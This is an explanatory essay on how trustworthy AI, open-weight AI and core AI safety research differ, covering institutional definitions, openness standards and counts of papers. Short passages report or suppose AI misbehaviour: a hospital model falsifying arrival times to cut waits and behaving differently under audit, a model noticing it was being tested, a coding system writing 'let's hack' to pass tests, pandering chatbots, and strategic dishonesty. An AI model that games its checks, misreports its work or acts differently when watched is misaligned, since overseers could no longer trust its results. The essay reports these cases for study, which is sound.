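# Trustworthy and open AI research, and how it differs from AI safety research

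## What trustworthy AI, open AI and AI safety mean

Trustworthy AI research tries to build AI systems that people have good reason to rely on. Its aims include reliability, robustness, privacy, fairness, explainability and accountability. In open AI research (no connection with the company OpenAI), researchers publish models, data, code and methods so that others can inspect them and build on them. AI safety research, in the wide sense, covers nearly any harm from AI. In the narrow sense, it addresses severe harm from capable systems, whether because a system pursues goals nobody intended, people lose control of it, or somebody uses it for catastrophic ends. "Core safety research" is a convenient name for the narrow sense.

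These fields overlap, and people who work in them disagree about how much. A technique that makes a medical model fairer may do nothing about a system that works against its operators. Publishing a model lets more people find its faults, but some may misuse it. Researchers therefore need evidence about which work on trustworthiness also lowers the risk of severe harm, and whether openness lowers or raises that risk.

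### From trustworthy computing to trustworthy AI

The word "trustworthy" came to AI from the study of computer networks. In 1999 a committee of the US National Research Council published *Trust in Cyberspace*, a report on the systems of computers, communication lines and people that run telephone exchanges, banks and power grids. The committee called such a system trustworthy if it does what people expect, and nothing else, despite outside disruption, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attacks. It named six dimensions of trustworthiness: correctness, reliability, security, privacy, safety and survivability. The committee chose a new word to cover all six because each already had its own specialists with their own priorities.

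The committee also warned that the dimensions conflict with each other. For example, a second copy of a component makes a system more reliable but gives attackers another place to break in. The committee wanted systems to behave well and people to have grounds to believe that they will continue to. Those grounds are hard to get because testing can reveal a flaw but can never show that none remain, and every method of assurance assumes that designers know in advance what "correct" means, which the committee thought unrealistic.

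Industry quickly took up the idea. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security specialist Michael Howard recalled that his colleague Craig Mundie proposed four pillars (security, privacy, reliability and business practices), which led to a well-known memo by Bill Gates in January 2002.

In *Trustworthy AI* (2021), the computer scientist Jeannette Wing applied the term to machine learning. Over two decades, she observed, "trustworthy" had come to mean reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI she added accuracy on new data, robustness to changes in the input, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability, and ethical data collection and use of results, and she left the list open. Graffiti on a stop sign, which can make an image classifier miss the sign, shows why robustness matters. Wing extended the list because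 engineers can mostly describe ordinary software as a machine that moves between states by fixed rules, while a learned model is probabilistic and depends on its training data. She expected trade-offs among the AI properties too, such as losing some accuracy to make a model fairer.

Safety is one of about a dozen properties on that list, where it is explained as "Does the system do no harm?" In AI safety research, it is the whole subject.

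### Core safety research

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave AI safety research much of its vocabulary. The paper is about accidents, meaning cases where a designer had a task in mind but the finished system produced harmful results that nobody expected. Amodei and colleagues thought a productive discussion did not require extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines, and used an office cleaning robot as their example.

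The robot can go wrong in five ways. It may knock over a vase because the direct route is faster (a negative side effect). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera, which meets the objective as written but defeats its purpose (reward hacking). It should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask a person about every object, so its designers need a way to supervise it with few checks (scalable oversight). It may try a wet mop on an electrical socket while it learns (unsafe exploration). It may also use behaviour it learned in the office on a factory floor, where that behaviour is dangerous (distributional shift).

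Simple fixes tend to create new problems. If the designer penalises every difference between the room's current state and its starting state, the robot will leave the vase intact, but as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, it will also resist changes that other people make.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists several related topics near its end: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Amodei and colleagues called them urgent and expected fruitful overlap, but left them to other researchers. Most of these topics now belong to trustworthy AI. Robustness to unfamiliar inputs, which the paper does cover, belongs to both trustworthy AI and AI safety.

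The scope of AI safety research has since widened. A 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues added monitoring and effects on whole social systems, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). Attention has also moved to systems much more capable than a cleaning robot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. It defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". AI safety also covers misuse. In the year before that report, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

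Researchers disagree about whether misuse belongs under "safety". In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose using "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. If noise on the line may garble it, she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob recomputes to detect changes. But an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against deliberate changes. The two threats require different tools, which is a good reason to keep the terms separate. Lin, Sun and Shroff acknowledge, though, that others use "safety" for both, and most practitioners of core safety research understand it to include catastrophic misuse.

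Much of the remaining confusion comes from three related terms. AI ethics is about which uses of AI are right and who owes what to whom. Trustworthy AI is about whether a given system has the properties that would justify relying on it. AI security is about whether an adversary can steal, corrupt or manipulate the system.

### One hospital model, two sets of questions

Suppose a hospital trains a model to rank emergency patients by urgency, using their symptoms, vital signs and records. A researcher in trustworthy AI would first check whether it is equally accurate for different groups. The model might be right about 95 per cent of patients overall and still miss twice as many heart attacks in women as in men. The researcher would then consider privacy, and whether someone could extract a former patient's details from the model. The National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness*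 (2021) records a workshop at which Ilya Mironov of Facebook described attacks on GPT-2, an early text generator, that recovered names and addresses from its training data, including some that had appeared there only once. The researcher would also ask whether a nurse can find out why the model put a patient near the bottom, and who is responsible for a wrong ranking.

A model can score well on accuracy even though it has learned the wrong thing. Katherine Heller, of Duke University and Google, told the same workshop about models that identify serious skin lesions. They were built on clinical images that came largely from patients who had already had surgery, and they relied heavily on the scars. They therefore did worse on the people such a tool is meant for, those with serious lesions who still needed an operation.

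Suppose the hospital replaces its model with a far more capable one that orders tests, assigns beds, writes to ambulance crews and runs through the night with hardly anyone watching. Its developers trained it to shorten waiting times. A core safety researcher wants to know whether it pursues what the hospital wants or only what the hospital measures. It might cut the average wait by sending difficult patients elsewhere or by changing patients' recorded arrival times. The researcher also wants to know whether it would behave the same when nobody checks. If it can tell an audit from an ordinary night, good audit results are weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. Other safety questions are whether it would let staff switch it off and whether an intruder could use its medical knowledge to make people ill.

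A system can pass one examination and fail the other. The successor might follow the hospital's wishes and still reproduce a bias in the old records that no one there has noticed. The first model might have the same error rate for every group of patients, but that would be no evidence of how a system with much more power would use that power.

Some questions belong to both fields. Amodei and colleagues described distributional shift as a model learning from one distribution of data, *p*₀, and then working on another, *p*\*. They wanted the model to perform well on *p*\* often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or call a person. A triage model trained before an epidemic and its successor both need these abilities. The lesion classifier's scar problem also looks like a small version of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misgeneralisation,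 where a system learns a goal that fits its training data but carries over wrongly to new data. At the 2021 workshop, Aleksander Madry of MIT used the word "alignment" for this gap between succeeding at a task and grasping the intended concept. But the lesion classifier only labels pictures, and only experiments can settle whether a fix for its fault would help with a system that plans or acts.

### Weights, training and safeguards

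How open an AI model is depends on what its developer releases. A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, together determine the model's output for a given input. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this a great many times. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. The hospital could fine-tune a general language model on its own triage notes at far less cost than building one from scratch.

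A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are built into the weights, as when a developer trains a model to refuse requests for weapon designs. Others are separate from the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, checks on who holds an account, and staff who look for abuse. The difference matters a great deal once other people have a copy of the weights, because anyone who runs the model on their own machine can choose not to run the filters and can use fine-tuning to try to remove the refusals.

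### Degrees of openness

*Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, published on an OECD website, explains that openness is a matter of degree because a developer can open or close each part of a model separately.

At the closed end, a company keeps the weights to itself and offers access through its own chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The hospital sends patient data to the company and gets a ranking back. The company can watch for abuse and can repair or withdraw the model at any time, but outsiders can study only the model's answers.

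An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The hospital could run such a model without its records leaving the building, and could adapt it to its own patients. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation, so another team could in principle rebuild it and trace a strange ranking back to the records that produced it. A company can publish its methods and evaluations at any of these levels of openness. It can describe how it trained a model and which tests the model failed without ever releasing the weights, or release the weights and disclose very little about training and testing.

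*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties of open models, taken from earlier work, that bring both benefits and risks: wider access, more room to customise, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and the developer's inability to monitor its use. How much danger the last two add depends on marginal risk, which is the risk beyond what existing tools already pose.

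### Why "open source" is often the wrong name

Companies often call open-weight models "open source". In software, that term requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the program, and access to the source code, the form in which a programmer would normally make changes. With only the weights, people can run and fine-tune a model, but they cannot see how it was made.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source software, has written an Open Source AI Definition that keeps the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make those freedoms practical, it requires three things: the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Weights released without the code and data information do not qualify. *The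 Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the organisation's page of answers to common questions, reports results from volunteers who tested the definition on some older models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, incompatible legal terms or both. The organisation stressed that these results were not certifications.

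The definition does not require developers to release training data they cannot lawfully share. Some people object that nobody can fully reproduce or examine a model without all the data. The Open Source Initiative replied that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, and gave medicine as its main example. A hospital could not publish its patients' records, but it could describe them in enough detail for another hospital to build a data set with the same structure from its own patients.

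White and colleagues prefer to split the idea in two. "Openness" in their framework concerns licences, and "completeness" concerns how many of 17 components a developer releases. They sort releases into three classes:

| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, and short descriptions of the model and its data |
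| II, Open Tooling | All of that, plus the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data |
| I, Open Science | All of that, plus a research paper, the training data, the code that prepared it, and copies of the weights saved during training |

The two standards classify some releases differently. A Class III release counts as open in the framework but fails the Open Source AI Definition because it lacks the training code. The hospital's model could meet the definition with its patient records withheld, but it could never reach Class I. White and colleagues recommend calling a release "open-weight" if it offers little beyond downloadable weights.

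Neither standard tests whether a model is fair, accurate or safe. The Open Source Initiative says that its definition does not enforce ethical, trustworthy or responsible practice, and leaves that to a separate discussion. A model whose licence forbids harmful uses does not qualify as open source. White and colleagues class BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research collaboration, as only "source-available" because its licence restricts what people may do with it.

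## What published definitions and research agendas include

Anyone can check a model release against a list of required files, but there is no universally accepted list for trustworthiness or safety. In *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis on autonomous systems, Cano Córdoba (2025) wrote that there is no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy or on who has the authority to define it. Several public bodies and funders have still published definitions and research agendas. These documents show what each institution includes under a given term, and they differ enough that readers can infer very little from the term alone.

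### The European and American lists

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) came from 52 experts whom the European Commission had appointed from companies, universities and non-governmental organisations. They received more than 500 comments on a first draft. In their view, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The European Audiovisual Observatory, in its summary, lists four ethical principles behind the guidelines: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The experts then set seven requirements, which Cano Córdoba explains roughly as follows:

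- Human agency and oversight: people can approve the system's decisions, watch over them or keep overall command.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is reliable, resists attack and has a fallback for unexpected situations.
- Privacy and data governance: the operator protects personal data and controls who may use it.
- Transparency: people know they are dealing with AI, and can get an explanation suited to them.
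- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits everyone, including future generations.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the data and design, and people have a way to seek redress.

Safety shares a heading with robustness and has its usual engineering meaning. No heading specifically covers systems that evade their overseers, although a reader could interpret "human agency and oversight" broadly enough to include them.

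The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a similar list in its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: it gives valid results reliably; it is safe; it is secure enough to withstand attacks and unexpected conditions; its operators are open about it and answer for what it does; people can explain and interpret its output; it protects privacy; and it treats people fairly, which means keeping harmful bias in check. According to *NIST AI RMF*, an arc42 page for software engineers that paraphrases the framework, "safe" means roughly that the system poses no unacceptable risk to people's health, safety or property. NIST expects organisations to balance the seven characteristics, and is now revising the framework.

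### Two research agendas

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, uses "trustworthy" for something much closer to core safety research. Its 2026 agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, has three aims: to characterise and forecast misalignment in the most advanced systems, to develop measurements and interventions that still work under new conditions, and to find ways to oversee systems that are more capable than their supervisors or that interact with each other.

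The agenda distinguishes two ways training can produce the wrong behaviour. In misspecification, the stated objective fails to capture what people want, as when the hospital's system shortens the average wait by changing arrival times. In underspecification, many solutions fit the training data, and training produces one that fails elsewhere. For example, a model might learn to pass safety tests rather than to be safe, because the two look alike during training.

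Schmidt Sciences will not consider research on fairness, accountability or bias under this call unless it bears on the questions in the agenda. It also excludes policy work, watermarking and safeguards such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and it sends projects that are only about interpretability to a separate pilot programme. Several of the seven characteristics in NIST's list for trustworthy AI therefore do not qualify on their own. Schmidt Sciences also uses the label "safe-ai" for the programme, in the web address of a nearly identical version of the text.

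*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to agree on priorities for AI safety research across countries and companies, written after a conference with participants from 11 countries. It divides technical safety research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Research on how society can cope with AI is a subsection of control.

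*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides research into four parts: risk assessment; the development of trustworthy, secure and reliable systems; control; and societal resilience, which had not been a separate part a year earlier. Societal resilience includes incident response, faster repair of software vulnerabilities and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Casper and Mindermann gave it more prominence because incidents of misuse and malfunction had grown, and they took this as a sign that prevention alone was not enough. They also thought prevention was especially hard for open-weight models, which they estimated trail the best closed models by only 3 to 12 months.

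| Topic | High-Level Expert Group on AI | NIST | Schmidt Sciences | Casper and Mindermann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Half of one requirement | One of seven characteristics | The purpose of the programme | The subject of the whole document |
| Reliability and robustness | The other half of that requirement | Two characteristics | Behaviour under new conditions and pressure | Part of developing trustworthy systems |
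| Privacy | A requirement, with data governance | A characteristic | No section in the agenda | No numbered heading; a topic for field tests |
| Fairness | A requirement | A characteristic | Out of scope unless tied to the agenda | No numbered heading; brief discussion of bias |
| Explanation | A requirement (transparency) | A characteristic | Separate programme for interpretability alone | Interpretability, as a form of verification |
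| Accountability | A requirement | A characteristic, with transparency | Out of scope unless tied to the agenda | Audits and incident reports |
| Human oversight | A requirement, with human agency | No characteristic of its own | Part of the third aim | Control, one of four parts |
| Effects on society | A requirement | No characteristic of its own | Policy is out of scope | Societal resilience, one of four parts |

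### How the nesting reverses

NIST treats safety as one part of trustworthiness, while in the Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann treat developing trustworthy systems as one part of safety research. These views conflict less than they seem to, because they classify different things. NIST lists the properties of a system for people who must decide whether to rely on it. The Singapore Consensus maps a field of research, including work that doesn't concern the properties of any AI system. For example, screening DNA orders may stop someone who has got dangerous help from a model, though it doesn't make the model safer.

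Even the Singapore Consensus does not use "trustworthy" consistently. Casper and Mindermann limit the document to technical safety research "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", so trustworthiness is the aim of all four parts as well as the title of one. Tegmark and colleagues had defined "safe" as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", which nearly makes the words synonyms. They wrote that different authors use definitions that are not equivalent, and that they did not claim theirs were better than the alternatives.

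Other documents use the same terms differently. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, includes bias and false statements under safety, and defines trustworthiness as a combination of safety, security and assurance. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey about systems that act on their own, has two core dimensions: safety with robustness, and privacy with system security. It treats fairness and value alignment only as complementary concerns.

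An audit for racial bias therefore counts as safety work under the NVIDIA framework and fairness work under the NIST framework. Schmidt Sciences would not fund such an audit unless it served its research agenda. The importance given to alignment also varies, from the unifying theme of one programme on trustworthy AI to a side topic in a survey of the same subject.

### A list by safety researchers

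A group of researchers compiles a list of technical AI safety work every year. For the 2025 edition, which covers the twelve months to the end of November, they defined AI safety as technical work meant to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects. They went through more than 2,000 links and kept about 700.

The compilers sorted the work by research agenda. One large branch covers ways to understand and control the behaviour of current models without looking inside them, such as better training, monitoring, or procedures for getting useful work out of a system that may be hostile. Another is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Other branches cover systems that are safe by construction, the use of AI to supervise other AI, mathematical theory, groups of interacting systems, and evaluations. The compilers listed 57 outputs from people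 who attack or provoke current models to see what they do and 44 on sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, but only six on debate between models and five on making open-weight models less harmful.

They left out misuse, policy, strategy, societal resilience, AI rights, general capability tests, standards and legislation, so their list excludes most of the fourth part of the Singapore Consensus. They also have no heading for fairness, privacy or accountability. The closest is a group of nine outputs on aligning AI when people and cultures hold different values. Bias appears as one of several faults that researchers might trace to training data.

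The compilers said they ignored misuse, but they included tests of whether models know how to make biological and chemical weapons, and defences against people who try to get round a model's safeguards. They also warned that they were not specialists in most of the topics and had spent about two hours on each entry. A reader from one of the listed groups reported that the papers listed under its entry did not exist. The list is useful for seeing what safety researchers consider part of their field, but its counts are rough.

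### Intentions and results

Agendas record what people intend to do, or hope that others will do. Schmidt Sciences wrote its agenda for applicants, who can get up to $1 million in the lower tier and $5 million or more in the upper one, according to *Schmidt Sciences*, a funding notice from the Technion, an Israeli university. Grants that large give researchers a reason to use the funder's terms for work they already wanted to do. Cano Córdoba similarly suspected that institutions may emphasise certain aspects of trustworthiness to serve their own interests.

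The projects a programme features can also differ from its stated scope. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, the programme's main page, features projects on guardrails for advanced models, defences against instructions hidden in a model's input, and privacy among interacting agents. The current agenda, however, excludes model safeguards and has no section on privacy. Some of these projects may have come from earlier calls with different rules, and others may be more theoretical than their titles suggest.

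A reader can't infer what a list contains from who wrote it. CSER, a research centre that studies existential risk, reported that its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was one of the EU's 52 experts and that two other people had contributed advice. But none of the experts' seven requirements mentions loss of control or human extinction in its heading.

Casper and Mindermann sought points of broad agreement, so their consensus document may omit topics that divide researchers or give them less space. The new part on societal resilience shows a change of emphasis among the contributors, but it is not evidence that anyone has moved money or staff, or that the methods work. Casper and Mindermann also thought that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, so progress on a research priority may not change what companies do.

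Published papers are better evidence of what researchers work on than definitions and research agendas are. In the sample of papers studied in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), only the safety papers used words for catastrophic risk.

### Four tests

The labels overlap so much that it is more useful to ask about the work itself. The agendas suggest four questions, although no institution uses them as a set.

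Safety agendas vary in the severity of the harms they target. Casper and Mindermann include pandemics and loss of control, but also sexual deepfakes and chatbots that reinforce a user's harmful beliefs. The last two are serious, and some people have died, but core safety research is about catastrophes that could kill a large part of the population.

One question is whether an AI system could itself work against the people who oversee it. Most methods in trustworthy AI assume that examining a system does not change its behaviour. Casper and Mindermann describe a case that cast doubt on this assumption. When Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested Anthropic's model Claude 4.6, its output often mentioned that it was in a test. Apollo Research concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Such remarks show that a model may behave differently outside a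 test, but not that it is hostile. Casper and Mindermann thought current systems still lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control.

Schmidt Sciences asks for "safety scaling laws", which would describe how risky properties change with a model's size, computing time and tools. Casper and Mindermann expect risk to rise when a system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is easy to control because it is highly intelligent in only one domain and has no autonomy. A robotic lawnmower is also easy to control because, although it is autonomous, it has little generality or intelligence. Some faults become rarer as models improve. Casper and Mindermann report that the most advanced models now make fewer accidental false statements, although researchers have also found cases of strategic dishonesty.

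Research methods differ in whether they assume that people have already specified the right behaviour. Engineers separate verification (whether they built the system right) from validation (whether they built the right system). Cano Córdoba's thesis is a good example of work on verification. He studied "shields", programs that check a system's decisions and override those that break a rule. In a driving simulator, shields kept cars from hitting other road users. He also used shields to keep a sequence of decisions about people within a limit on unequal treatment, while interfering as little as possible. In both cases someone must write the rule first, and the shield cannot detect that the rule is wrong.

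In alignment research, the rule itself is often the problem. A chatbot trained to say things users approve of may learn to pander to them. In another case that Casper and Mindermann describe, a system doing programming tasks wrote "let's hack" and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the intended problems.

### Applying the tests to five kinds of research

| Research | Severe harm? | Might the system oppose its overseers? | Worse with capability? | Correct specification assumed? |
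|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness auditing | Serious, seldom catastrophic | Usually not considered | Not necessarily | Yes, once people choose a measure |
| Differential privacy | Serious, seldom catastrophic | No | Partly | Yes |
| Adversarial robustness | Depends on what the attacker gains | No, the opponent is a person | The stakes rise | Mostly |
| Interpretability | Depends on the use | In some uses | Depends on the use | Not when researchers look for unintended goals |
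| Scalable oversight | Usually | Often | Yes | No |

Research can count as core safety research because of its answer to just one of these questions. For example, developers who remove texts about biological hazards from training data are trying to prevent a catastrophe. They do not assume that the model will resist them, and they take for granted that help with such hazards is unwanted. This work counts as core safety research only because of the severity of the harm it aims to prevent. The other questions are more useful for identifying research on misalignment and loss of control.

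An auditor who compares a triage model's errors for women and men is looking for a fault that can kill patients, though one at a time. The fault does not necessarily grow with capability, because simple and advanced models can both copy a bias from old records. People disagree about which measure of fairness the auditor should use, so fairness researchers face a specification problem before the audit starts. Casper and Mindermann think disagreement about how AI should behave cannot be fully resolved. They also warn of "pluralism washing", in which technical ways of balancing people's views distract from systematic bias and unequal power. If the model can recognise an audit, the auditor faces the same problem as Apollo Research.

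Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Developers add random noise during training, so that the finished model would probably be much the same with or without that person's record. Because the guarantee comes from the training procedure, it holds however capable the model is. But it does not cover private facts that a more capable model may be able to work out from scraps of public information. A model can also satisfy this mathematical definition of privacy while pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

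Research on adversarial robustness assumes an opponent who is a person outside the system, so Lin and colleagues would put it under security. An attacker may gain very little or may gain instructions for a weapon, and the second possibility becomes more worrying as models learn more. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition in which people found more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial systems, but they add that developers have made such attacks take much more effort than before. Researchers mostly assume that they know which requests a model should refuse, which is less safe to assume when an attacker splits a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Casper and Mindermann's agenda makes adversarial robustness a priority, whereas the Schmidt Sciences agenda excludes the search for new attacks unless it contributes to the basic science of robustness.

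"Interpretability" can mean two different activities. One is giving people explanations they can use, such as a nurse in a hospital, which is close to what the EU experts meant by transparency. The other is reading a model's internal representations for signs of deception or an unintended goal, which is what safety researchers want to do. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) pairs transparency with interpretability because both address opaque models, and it pairs accountability with scalable oversight. Reading internal representations might help protect against a system that misleads its overseers, which an explanation for a nurse would do little to prevent, and it might also expose a mistake in the specification. Some developers already use it to supplement their alignment tests, but it is uncertain whether it works well enough, and Casper and Mindermann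 find it unclear how far the newer techniques improve on simpler ones.

Scalable oversight covers ways for weaker supervisors to check stronger systems, such as breaking a hard task into parts that people can verify or having two models argue in front of a judge. Oversight gets harder as the gap in capability widens. Supervisors cannot assume the specification is correct, because their own judgements provide the training signal and a system may learn to exploit their errors. Schmidt Sciences also wants to know whether such checks still work when models change their behaviour because someone is monitoring them.

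Scalable oversight therefore looks like core safety research on all four questions, but these questions sort research by the problem it addresses and cannot establish that it lowers risk. Casper and Mindermann point out that developers could use the same techniques to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor, and they warn against "safetywashing", by which they mean using safety to justify research that has no net safety benefit.

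## What counts of papers and co-authors show

Several groups have counted papers on trustworthy AI and AI safety, sorted them by subject and traced which researchers write together. The totals depend heavily on which papers each group decides to include.

### Why keywords mislead

The easiest way to choose which papers to count is to search for particular words. For *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Probasco, Toney and Curlee at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021. They used 13 terms, nearly all from NIST's framework. They added "trust" and left out "valid" and "accurate", because almost every AI paper aims to be both. At least one term appeared in 322,209 papers, or 14 per cent.

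They then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each term, 650 in all. About half of the "safety" papers were about using AI to make something else safer, for example by detecting whether workers were wearing helmets. About half of the "security" papers applied AI to problems such as cybersecurity, and in another eight the word appeared only in passing, as in "food security". In nearly two thirds of the "bias" papers, the word referred to a technical component of a learning algorithm rather than unfair discrimination. The most cited papers are not a random sample, so these fractions may not hold for all 322,209. But the fractions are large enough to make 14 per cent a poor estimate of the share of AI research that is about trustworthiness.

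Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, tried to solve this problem with citations. They used clusters of papers that cite each other, and kept the 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers contained one of the 13 terms. A paper in such a cluster can be relevant even if it uses none of the terms. Six of the clusters were about adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input or corrupts training data to make a model fail, and four were about deep learning more generally. The other eight covered explainable AI, algorithmic fairness, differential privacy, image privacy, speech data, word embeddings (numerical representations of words), robot security, and federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without collecting their data in one place.

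"Reliability" appeared in AI papers from 15,103 clusters and "safety" in papers from 9,120, but "fairness" appeared in only 958 clusters and "accountability" in 608. Toney and Probasco suggested that researchers in many fields treat reliability and safety as qualities to measure, while fairness and explainability have become subjects with their own specialists. "Safety" is probably also widespread partly because some papers are about physical safety, such as helmets and building sites.

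These papers were written before chatbots became widespread, so the 18 clusters describe the field as it was then. They still show that much research on trustworthy AI was about attacks and privacy, which is a problem for later studies that look for such research mainly at ethics conferences.

### How fast safety research is growing

In 2026 researchers classified every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. They used a language model to sort the 55,794 papers, by title and abstract, into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety.

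AI safety's share of conference papers rose slowly from 0.3 per cent in 2019 (nine papers) to 1.5 per cent in 2023. It then rose faster, to 4.2 per cent in 2024 and 6.1 per cent in 2025. In 2026 it was 8.3 per cent (999 papers), excluding NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The conferences also grew several times over, so the share is a better measure of safety's growth than the number of papers.

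Most of the growth came from outside the established safety organisations. The researchers searched the safety papers for links to a list of such organisations and their funders. They found a link in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that they could retrieve. They estimated missing about 10 per cent of affiliations, too few to explain the fall in the share of papers with a link. New people may have taken up safety problems, or people may have started to describe familiar work as safety research. A classifier based only on titles and abstracts cannot easily distinguish these explanations.

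The choice of categories matters at least as much. The largest groups of safety papers were on interpretability (657), training models to be aligned (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), in which researchers attack a model to find its faults. Interpretability and adversarial robustness, which both have a long history in trustworthy AI, make up 41 per cent of the safety papers. Without them, safety's share for the whole period would be 2.5 per cent. The researchers did not count reliability, fairness or explainable AI, which shares many methods with interpretability, as safety. Including those subjects would have raised the share. The researchers acknowledged that the boundaries were fuzzy and published the model's reasoning for each paper.

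Some subjects central to core safety research hardly appear. The classifier found 34 papers on scheming and deception, and nine on the control of possibly hostile systems. But the researchers did not count preprints, workshop papers or blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears.

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a much broader definition. It counts research that aims to make AI systems do their intended jobs in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment and monitoring. It leaves out arguments about what fairness should mean and most work on privacy. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024 that some people in the field had criticized the use of "AI safety" to cover more than existential risk, while others had praised it.

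To apply its definition to millions of articles, ETO had staff label a sample by hand. It used the sample to choose simple rules, many based on keywords, then applied them to a larger set of articles and trained a classifier on the results. A rule qualified if at least 74 per cent of the articles it picked out were relevant, so some errors were inevitable. ETO warns in its *Documentation* that the figures are estimates and cover only articles with an English title or abstract.

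ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Both put safety at about 2 per cent of AI research. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an author at an American organisation and says these are 21 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on medical uses of AI made up roughly a tenth of AI research in the same years. There were therefore about 2 million AI articles, and slightly under 3 per cent of them were about safety.

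The conference classification found 585 safety papers for those six years, about a hundredth of ETO's total, mostly because it covered a much smaller literature. The three conferences accepted about 31,600 papers in that time, so safety's share was 1.9 per cent, not far from ETO's. This is weak confirmation, because ETO applied a broad definition to a literature that includes much applied work, while the conference study applied a narrow definition to papers mostly about methods.

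The growth rates differ more. ETO's count roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, rising by 312 per cent. The narrower conference count rose elevenfold between 2019 and 2023, although from only nine papers, and nearly tenfold again by 2026. Between 2019 and 2024, ETO's count rose by 66 per cent for the United States, 365 per cent for China and 1,481 per cent for India. The figures for China omit work published only in Chinese.

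### What ethics researchers mean by trustworthiness

Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). They found 241 that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that helped to explain or measure it.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the 43 papers with an international standard that lists the dimensions of trustworthiness. Transparency appeared in 21 papers, and accountability and explainability in 12. Robustness appeared in four, and safety and reliability in three each. The researchers concluded that system safety was not a prominent measure of trustworthiness at these conferences, even though NIST and the European Union treat it as a key part. They wondered whether the idea of safety was too vague for anyone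 to establish that a system is safe.

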